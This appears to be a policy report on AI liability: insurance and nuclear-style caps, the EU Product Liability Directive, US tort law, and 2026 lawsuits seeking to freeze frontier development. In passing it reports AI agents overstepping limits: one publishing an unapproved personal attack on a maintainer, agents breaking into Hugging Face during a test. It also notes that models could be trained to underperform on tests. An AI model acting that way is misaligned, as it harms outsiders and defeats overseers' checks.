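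Insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it, set safety rules, or make it pay part of each loss. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. But they don't always do so. Some have underpriced risks to win customers, encouraged superficial compliance, or even helped clients hide information. Competition is often the reason. For example, an insurer that pays for safety research has higher costs than its rivals, which can use the results for free.

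Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer to cover the few leading developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' accidents and would want to know if one of them was being careless. Trout thinks such an insurer probably wouldn't form unless the law required it. He would also ban pure *captives*, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because no outsider has money at stake in them.

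Insurers usually stay solvent by covering many small risks that are unlikely to cause losses at the same time. A mutual with five AI developers would instead cover a few enormous risks, and a flaw in a widely used training method could affect all of them. The plan therefore depends much more on good inspections than on spreading losses. If cover were strictly required, a developer that could not get it would have to stop development, so the requirement could also act as a pause.

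### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is Trout's main example. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the liability insurance for American plants, sends specialist engineers to inspect them. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry safety body. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and to the federal regulator. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

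Trout also wants to copy the liability rules for nuclear power, but only for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable for these. Their liability would be exclusive, so victims would sue the developer and not the cloud provider or the company that built the product. This would simplify lawsuits and prevent one accident from producing claims against many insured companies. A cap would limit the developer's liability.

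The cap is the most disputed part. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can get, as Kierans and colleagues explain. The limit is now about $16 billion. A plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million, and then every reactor operator in the country must contribute. European countries in the Paris Convention have at least €700 million of private cover, €500 million of national cover and €300 million provided jointly by member states, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

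A serious accident can cost far more than this. The Japanese government estimates the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at over 20 trillion yen, well above $100 billion. Japan did not cap the plant owner's liability, but the owner's assets could not cover the cost, and it survived only with government support.

Trout uses the same reasoning to defend a cap on liability. A developer's assets already limit what victims can collect, so lawmakers can improve on that limit by setting a cap well above those assets and requiring the developer to insure up to it. He expects that premiums would be too high for anyone to pay without a cap. He suggests that raising the cap far above roughly $200 billion would only make developers do less AI development, without making them more careful. But people who want a pause may consider less development the right response to a risk that large.

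The $200 billion figure is also out of date. In 2024 it was much more than a company like Anthropic could have paid, but Anthropic might now be able to pay about that much from its own funds. By Trout's reasoning, the cap would therefore have to be much higher. In the opening example, a $200 billion cap would cut the developer's expected liability from $500 million to $200 million.

Weil rejects the nuclear model of capped liability for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. Regulators also know how to make nuclear plants safe, so a weak financial incentive matters less for them. Nobody can yet write rules that would ensure frontier AI is safe, short of banning models above a certain capability. This objection is strong against a low cap but weaker against one higher than anything the developer could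 pay, because victims could never have collected the amount above it.

Deciding when the insurance policy applies is also difficult. Instruments can detect a release of radiation, but insurers and developers could argue for years about what counts as an AI incident and how severe it was.

### What insurers will cover now

Developers have very little insurance compared with these sums. In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though sources disputed the figure, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). That is 0.006 percent of the harm in the example. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Such a fund could pay victims faster, but it would not increase the total the company could pay, and no outside insurer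 would check the company's safety.

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Few are in use so far. Insurers also sell policies specifically for AI, but some cover only a named model used for its stated purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out nearly every frontier model.

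Insurers may get better at pricing AI risk. They lost a lot of money on cyberattacks in the 2010s because they had little experience of them, then raised premiums, narrowed their cover and learned to price the risk. But they learned from many attacks whose losses they could afford, and they can't learn to price a $5 trillion disaster in the same way.

Anthropic told investors much the same before it went public in November 2026. Its registration document, which it published on 26 October and amended on 2 November, warned about the scale of a possible AI catastrophe. The October version said that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover it, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's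 warning that it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, "or at all". Anthropic's insurance also did not fully pay for a non-catastrophic liability, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Companies have good legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in these documents, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The claim about insurers' capacity is easier to believe. Reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2025, and they also need it to cover losses from hurricanes and earthquakes.

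When Anthropic opposed parts of a California bill on frontier AI in 2024, its argument relied on liability to deter harm. It asked lawmakers to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred. Weil replied that this could not work for a catastrophe too large for the company and its insurers to pay for. In its filing, Anthropic now warns investors that such a catastrophe is possible.

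## What does the law on AI liability say now, and what reforms are proposed?

The claims that reach courts today involve far smaller harms than a $5 trillion disaster, and judges mostly handle them under laws that predate AI. The European Union has gone furthest in updating its rules. From 9 December 2026, its law on defective products covers software, so a developer can owe compensation even if it wasn't careless. The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so the outcome depends mainly on each state's *tort law*, the rules on compensation for wrongful harm.

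### Software becomes a product in the EU

The revised Product Liability Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and explicitly covers software. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, and that software used over the internet is covered too. Software is covered even if customers don't pay for it, including the free version of a chatbot. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity.

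A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, how secure it is against hackers, and whether it can keep learning after release. As long as the developer can still send out updates, it is also liable for defects that appear later, including those a security update could have fixed. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) compares a small software maker's position to a kettle manufacturer's. Judges have a fairly good idea of how safe a kettle should be, but there is no settled standard for frontier models.

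The victim has to show that the model on sale was defective, and the later release of a safer model doesn't prove this by itself. So a developer that skips a month of testing isn't automatically liable when its next version is safer.

The directive makes that easier to show than it would be in most courts. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a judge can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the evidence is too technical to settle the matter even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer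 can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules would help with the black-box problem. They would also help a victim who would narrowly lose an American negligence case because an extra month of testing had only a 50 percent chance of preventing the disaster. A European claimant doesn't have to name a precaution that the developer skipped. Disclosure helps less when the developer never ran the test, because there is no report to disclose.

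### What the directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, lost private data, and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. If a model brought down a hospital's computers, an injured patient could claim under the directive, but the hospital would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law.

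For harms the directive covers, neither a contract nor national law can limit what the developer owes the victim. The nuclear model, by contrast, caps liability. A third party's involvement doesn't reduce what the developer owes, so a developer whose insecure product lets in a hacker still owes the full amount. But the victim must prove that the product was defective, and a model that writes an ordinary email for a fraudster probably isn't.

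The *development risk defence* may be the main way for AI developers to avoid liability. A developer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Researchers understand frontier models poorly, so developers will probably use this defence often. But the test covers everyone's knowledge, not just the company's, including what people learned while the developer still controlled the product, so a published paper describing the flaw could defeat the defence. EU countries can depart from the defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several others are keeping it, while Finland's draft law leaves it out.

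A common problem for victims is that the developer is in another country. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company may well be liable, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. In the EU, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU is liable too, so the victim can sue someone there.

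### Which countries are ready?

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to have in place by 9 December. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had draft laws, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that parliament went further on evidence than the government's draft. German courts can order disclosure from suppliers, software providers and safety authorities that are not parties to the case. A frontier developer whose model runs inside another company's product could receive an order even if nobody has sued it. It could refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and the court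 can have an expert examine sensitive material, such as source code or training data, before the other side sees it.

Other countries were almost certain to be late. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Januschewsky wrote the same day that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law until the new one passes.

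The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Models on sale before then stay under the 1985 rules unless their developers change them so much that they count as new products. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, so the new rules should cover their current models soon after that date.

### Why the AI Liability Directive failed

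In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. It would have been most useful for claims that the product directive leaves out, including claims by companies.

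The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and formally withdrew it that October. The announcement came just after the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. American pressure may have played a part, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reported that the technology industry had also been pushing for simpler rules.

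Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her argument has some support, since countries already disagree about the development risk defence under the product directive. But the withdrawn proposal was meant to make some of the rules on fault-based claims uniform. Without it, those claims depend on 27 separate national laws, so withdrawing it hardly reduces the fragmentation.

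Members of the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal again in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act regulates developers but doesn't give victims a claim for damages, so it is a poor substitute for liability.

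Britain is moving in the same direction as the EU, but more slowly. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should fall under strict product liability. It expects to report in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

### How American courts treat a chatbot

People harmed by AI in the United States usually sue for negligence, product liability or both. Negligence is often hard to establish because a defendant is generally liable only for the kind of harm it could have foreseen, and no developer can predict which mistake a model will make next. Lior argues that the developer need only have been able to foresee the general type of failure. Yao accepts that this may create a duty of care, but points out that courts would still need a way to divide the blame between a developer and a user.

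Yao's own answer depends on who was directing the work. If the user controls every step, the AI is a tool, and ordinary product rules apply. If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, liability depends on whether the harmful step was part of what the user authorised. If the agent drifts away from anything the user approved, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for abandoning the job to do something else. Employers usually aren't liable for what an employee does on a frolic. With an AI agent there is no employee to sue, so the developer would be liable under strict product liability.

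It can be hard to divide responsibility between an AI agent's operator and its developer. In February 2026, a volunteer software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, respond to other programmers and write a blog, but hadn't authorised this post and reportedly didn't read it before it appeared. The developer had built a system that could publish without approval.

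To sue over a chatbot under product liability law, a plaintiff has to show that the chatbot is a product. Courts have traditionally applied this law to physical objects, not to the ideas in a book. The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas the chatbot expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

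The distinction makes sense for an age check but is harder to apply to the conversation, since a language model's design largely determines what it writes. European courts will probably face the same difficulty, because the directive covers software but not information.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which the family had also sued, agreed to settle that case and similar ones in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. The ruling therefore remains a single trial judge's decision, which other courts don't have to follow, and no jury decided whether the design caused the death. Secret settlements also do little to deter other developers, who can't see how much the companies paid.

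The suits against OpenAI bear more directly on how fast companies release models. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued the company in California. Raine, who was 16, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length before he died. His parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. OpenAI denies responsibility and says Raine misused the product. If a jury accepted the allegation, it would be treating a rushed release as carelessness, which Weil doubts courts will often do.

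In December 2025, the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was plotting against him. She had never agreed to OpenAI's terms of use and could not have protected herself by choosing another chatbot. This makes her case closer than the others to the harms that supporters of a pause worry about, which mostly fall on people who never chose to use the model. Causation is also harder to prove, because her son committed the killing.

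### California's two laws

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. A developer can still argue that its model didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault, so a victim still has to do most of the same work to win a case. The law could still matter a lot for AI agents, because many developers would otherwise argue first that the model acted on its own.

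Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second law, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. Supporters of liability had reason to worry about the original bill. Under that version, private organisations would have certified that developers had exercised "heightened care", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Certified developers would have received legal protection, the law firm Pillsbury wrote in April 2025, so developers could have paid a private body for access to this safe harbour.

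The final law contains no such protection. Under its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that met the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can show the jury a good audit, but the jury can still find the developer negligent. The audit can also help the victim if it reported a problem that the developer then ignored.

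Audits are voluntary, and failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable. California will designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but it has until January 2028 to write the application requirements. BSA, a software industry group, objected that this was premature because California doesn't generally require private companies to audit their AI. The practical effect will probably be small for a few years. If most leading developers later commission these audits, a jury may question why another developer didn't.

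### Proposals to widen or narrow liability

Some bills in Congress would expand AI developers' liability, and others would limit it. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products, which would settle the question in *Garcia* nationwide, and create a federal product liability claim. Victims, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings.

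The RISE Act, proposed by the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, would instead protect developers. If a doctor, lawyer or other professional used an AI tool and a client was harmed, the client could not sue the developer. This protection would apply only if the developer had published certain documents about how the model works and its limits, and had not been reckless. The bill rests on the idea that professionals should check the tool's work. That is reasonable for a legal brief, where a lawyer can check that the cited cases exist, but less so when the professional has no practical way to spot the error.

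Lummis introduced her bill in June 2025. Both bills expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless lawmakers pass them first. Durbin and Lummis are leaving the Senate, so other senators would have to take over their part of the work.

State lawmakers can go further than the AI LEAD Act. Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, a 2025 proposal that would make the developer strictly liable in some cases. The victim would have to prove that the AI did something that would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill would cover the agent that steals identities after a user tells it to start a profitable business.

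Some torts require a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive, and many people doubt that AI systems have one. The bill lets a court draw the same inference from the AI's behaviour as it would from a person's, unless the developer can rebut it. The court doesn't need to decide whether the AI really intended anything.

### Would fifty sets of rules be too many?

Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that Congress should stop states from making such rules. In Weil's summary, Frazier thinks that different liability rules in every state would slow innovation and hurt small developers most, because they are least able to keep track of the differences. He also thinks that it is too early to apply tort law to a technology whose norms are still forming, and that state governments and judges lack the expertise to apply it consistently.

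Weil replies that liability fragments a market much less than regulation does. Two states can require different safety reports, but the basic elements of negligence are similar everywhere. Strict liability requires no compliance, because the developer pays for the harm whatever precautions it took. A company can therefore respond the same way in every strict liability state, by making its model safer. Weil accepts that there is a case for a federal liability law, but not for blocking state rules when Congress has put nothing in their place.

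Weil's point about compliance is convincing, but strict liability rules can still differ on what counts as harm, who can sue and how much they can recover. A small developer would also need lawyers and insurance in every state where its model might hurt someone, and his reply doesn't deal with that cost.

Another problem with leaving strict liability to the states is that a single state adds very little deterrence, because courts often apply the law of the place where the injury happened. In the earlier example, a developer that had done its month of testing still expected its model to cause $100 million of harm, which it would not have to pay for under negligence. If this harm were spread evenly across the American population and only Rhode Island had strict liability, the developer would expect to pay about $300,000. If only California had it, the developer would expect to pay roughly $12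 million, still well below the $50 million that another month of delay costs. So those who want liability to slow releases need either a federal law or similar laws in most of the large states.

The dispute began over a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The House text exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable technology, so ordinary negligence claims would probably have survived, while laws written specially for AI, such as the Rhode Island bill, would not. Weil's warning that the freeze would leave "no accountability at all" was therefore too strong. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the freeze.

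In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state laws that conflict with his policy. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so preemption still needs Congress or a court. A broad freeze on state AI laws will be harder to pass once Democrats control Congress in January, though some of them might accept one in exchange for strong federal rules.

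### Do any of these rules reach training?

Most of these rules apply once a product is on the market. The EU directive exempts any manufacturer that proves it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. "Putting into service" means the first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and manufacturers include anyone who develops a product for their own use. If a company's engineers in Dublin used an unreleased model for their everyday work, a court might well find that the company had put it into service. The directive would almost certainly not cover a training run in Texas.

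| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Harm from a released model | Harm during training or internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to new products from 9 December; some national laws are late | Covered, for individuals | Only if the model is in service in the EU |
| Negligence in US states | In force | Covered | Covered |
| Product liability in US states | In force, but unsettled for chatbots | Probably covered | Generally not covered |
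| California AB 316 | In force | Removes the autonomy defence | Removes the autonomy defence |
| California SB 813 | In force from 1 January 2027 | An audit counts as evidence | An audit counts as evidence |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill from 2025; expires in January unless passed | Would be covered | Probably not covered |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | 2025 proposal | Would be covered in some cases | Unclear |

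Hugging Face would have no claim over the break-in under the EU directive, because it is a company and because OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test. It would, however, have a fairly good claim under American negligence law, because OpenAI had not run its existing monitors on the test. If California law applied, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents had acted autonomously.

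Even negligence law applies to training only when something goes wrong and hurts someone outside the company, so a developer that secretly trains a dangerous model without causing such harm owes nothing. None of these rules requires a developer to wait before starting a larger training run, though fear of a lawsuit may lead it to do so.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate among European politicians, set off by the recent incidents with AI agents, over who is responsible for harm during testing. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability act that covers testing and development. Stanciuc reports that Altman has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a rule would depend on what a model can do, not on whether the company has sold it, so it could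 apply as soon as the model gains that ability, possibly during training.

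## Can a court order AI development to stop?

A judge can order a company to stop doing something that harms the public, even if no statute requires the company to wait before training its next model. In autumn 2026, four nonprofits and nine states asked American courts to restrict the development of new models. The nonprofits are seeking the broadest restriction, a simultaneous freeze at five companies.

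### The nonprofits' complaint

On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. According to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*, they also want to stop work on AI that keeps improving itself without human oversight.

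The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice and lets a judge order a company to stop one. Plaintiffs can often use it to enforce other laws, including some that give private citizens no right to sue. In an earlier suit, plaintiffs used it to argue that ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called the theories in that case untested.

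The nonprofits allege that the companies violate three California policies: to promote the safe development of frontier AI, to keep businesses from creating a public nuisance, and to protect computers from unauthorised access. For the third, they point to the Hugging Face break-in and several later attacks by AI agents. They also cite the state law that stops a developer from blaming its AI for acting autonomously.

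Much of the evidence in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* comes from the companies and their leaders. The lawyers quote Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", Musk's warning of "civilization destruction" and Anthropic's statement that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. They write that the defendants are "not wrong" about these risks.

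A company can't easily call a danger imaginary after its chief executive has described it to reporters. But some of the quotations are weak evidence. Altman said in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world." Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar who quoted the remark when he sued OpenAI in Hawaii, concedes in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that Altman was probably joking. If quoting executives in lawsuits works, they may stop talking about the risks in public.

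### What the states want

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June, after prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. He also wants OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and misrepresenting how safe it is, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

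Uthmeier also relies on OpenAI's own statements. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that his motion quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes Uthmeier as writing that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models, and that policy should cover the whole industry. It ended that pause by its own decision on 1 October, which supports Uthmeier's argument that a voluntary pause isn't enough.

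On 14 October, eight more attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis's *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026). The states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT has coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled people about its safety. They want money and a ban on OpenAI developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which cites Reuters. OpenAI says it has introduced protections for younger users and will keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*.

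These are all allegations. The main ruling so far is about which court should hear Florida's case. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, and Florida called the move an attempt to delay the litigation (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Florida's request for a halt was still pending in mid-November (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

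The development limits don't fit the harms that the states mainly allege. If a judge found that ChatGPT had encouraged a teenager's suicide, the obvious remedies would be age checks, warnings and changes to how the chatbot talks about suicide. A ban on self-improving models would do little to protect other teenagers. Judges are supposed to fit an injunction to the harm, so they will probably consider the consumer protections first and may never get to the development limits.

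Some plaintiffs ask for far less. In April, a woman asked a court to make OpenAI cut off her former boyfriend, who she said had stalked her during a delusion that ChatGPT fuelled (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*, 2026). Her request concerned one user and one danger, and a judge could check fairly easily whether OpenAI had obeyed.

### Can the nonprofits sue at all?

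Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits claim that the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from planned work, according to the Associated Press's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

Staff time spent responding to AI could be enough to let an advocacy group sue. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let the California Medical Association proceed with a suit against an insurer because its staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. Time spent on the lawsuit itself did not count. Public Citizen, which works on many subjects, might be able to show that its staff dropped another project to deal with AI. The Alliance for Secure AI will find this harder, because responding to AI is its ordinary work.

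Federal courts have become stricter about this kind of claim, so the nonprofits had a good reason to choose a state court. If they lose on this point, a public official could bring much the same case. California's attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney can sue under the same law without having lost anything. They cite this power in *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*.

### Is a future disaster a nuisance?

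A public nuisance in California is something that harms health or interferes with the enjoyment of life or property, and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Smoke from a factory is a standard example. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable.

The nonprofits rely on both past incidents and future harm, and each has a weakness. A past break-in at one company doesn't obviously affect a community, and the models involved would stay in use under the proposed freeze, which covers only more capable ones. The nonprofits answer that the risk rises with capability, but that makes their case depend on harm that hasn't happened yet.

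California courts have been wary of such claims. In 1994 an appeals court rejected a suit by property owners who feared that fuel tanks at an airport would explode. It held that fear of a future injury can't by itself support a *private* nuisance claim, the kind that protects the use of one's own land. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that two men who had sued over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had no standing because their fear was speculative. They thought the collider might create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

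The best precedent for the nonprofits is from Illinois. In 1981 the state's supreme court ordered a company to close its chemical waste landfill in the village of Wilsonville and dig up the waste, although the site had not yet poisoned anyone and the company had state permits. The judges found it highly probable that the site would cause serious harm, and one of them added that a smaller probability should be enough when the possible harm is more severe. On that view, a small chance of a catastrophe could justify freezing AI development.

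But the Illinois judges had evidence about the soil, the chemicals and the mine tunnels under the site. No expert can describe in comparable detail how the next frontier model would cause a disaster. Amodei's 25 percent is about the future of AI as a whole, not the next model. However, Florida's motion quotes Paul Christiano, a new OpenAI board member, who sees "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term.

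What AI companies know about the danger also matters. In a California case about lead paint, an appeals court in 2017 held three manufacturers liable for a nuisance because they had promoted the paint for home use while knowing it was hazardous. AI executives' warnings could help prove the same kind of knowledge. But the lead paint was already on the walls of thousands of homes, while the executives are warning about future harm.

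### How judges weigh hardship

If the nonprofits want a freeze before the trial ends, the judge has to compare the harm of waiting with the harm of acting too soon. A Vermont court, ruling on a man's request to stop some software updates, called an injunction an extraordinary remedy that courts don't routinely grant. The court said that a temporary order issued before the other side is heard requires specific facts showing "immediate and irreparable" injury.

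Judge Richard Posner expressed the comparison as a formula in 1986. A judge should grant the order if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂,

where P is the chance that the plaintiff wins at trial, H₁ is the irreparable harm if the judge refuses the order, and H₂ is the irreparable harm if the judge grants it. California judges consider much the same things less formally.

Suppose a freeze until trial would cost the companies and their customers $50 billion, and the nonprofits have a 10 percent chance of winning. The expected harm from refusing the freeze would have to exceed $450 billion to justify it. If the feared disaster would do $5 trillion of damage, the freeze would have to reduce the chance of it happening before the trial by 9 percentage points. If the nonprofits had an even chance of winning, 1 percentage point would be enough. Experts disagree about these probabilities by a factor of 100 or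 more, so a judge could justify either decision.

A court would also weigh the harm to customers. One Anthropic customer sued the government over the federal order that made the company switch off two models in June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The nonprofits' freeze would harm customers less, because they would keep the models they already use.

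Private plaintiffs who win an interim order in California normally have to provide security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. A judge has some discretion over the amount, but even 1 percent of $50 billion would be $500 million, far more than these nonprofits could offer. State governments generally don't have to provide security, which gives an attorney general a large practical advantage.

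### Is this a question for lawmakers?

When Hunt sued in Hawaii, OpenAI argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. The companies can make a similar argument in California, where lawmakers have considered the subject several times. The governor vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed a less strict one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to stop training.

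In 1999, the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law against something the legislature has permitted. The court added that failing to prohibit an activity is different from permitting it. SB 53 doesn't expressly permit anyone to build dangerous models, so the nonprofits have a reasonable reply. Still, California judges can decline such a case if it would make them decide complex economic policy or do a regulator's job, as ordering an open-ended freeze on five of the world's most valuable companies probably would.

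### What would "more capable" mean?

A company that disobeys an injunction can be tried for contempt, so the order has to state clearly what the company may not do. A ban on developing a "more capable" model would be too vague, because a new model might be better at mathematics and worse at writing code. The same model's test scores can also vary widely depending on the software around it and how long it may work on a problem.

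A company usually learns how capable a model is by training and testing it, so it might not discover that it had broken the proposed order until it had built the model. It could also break the order by fixing a safety problem if the fix made the model more reliable at ordinary work.

"Current" is unclear as well. If unreleased models count as current, the freeze would let OpenAI release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved over safety.

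A judge could replace the phrase with something measurable, such as a limit on training compute or scores on a fixed set of tests. But compute limits become less effective as methods improve, and developers could train a model to do badly on particular tests. A judge could also appoint experts to monitor compliance, as a committee of three technical specialists did for years after the antitrust case against Microsoft. However, that committee checked whether Microsoft shared technical information with competitors, which is much easier to define than capability.

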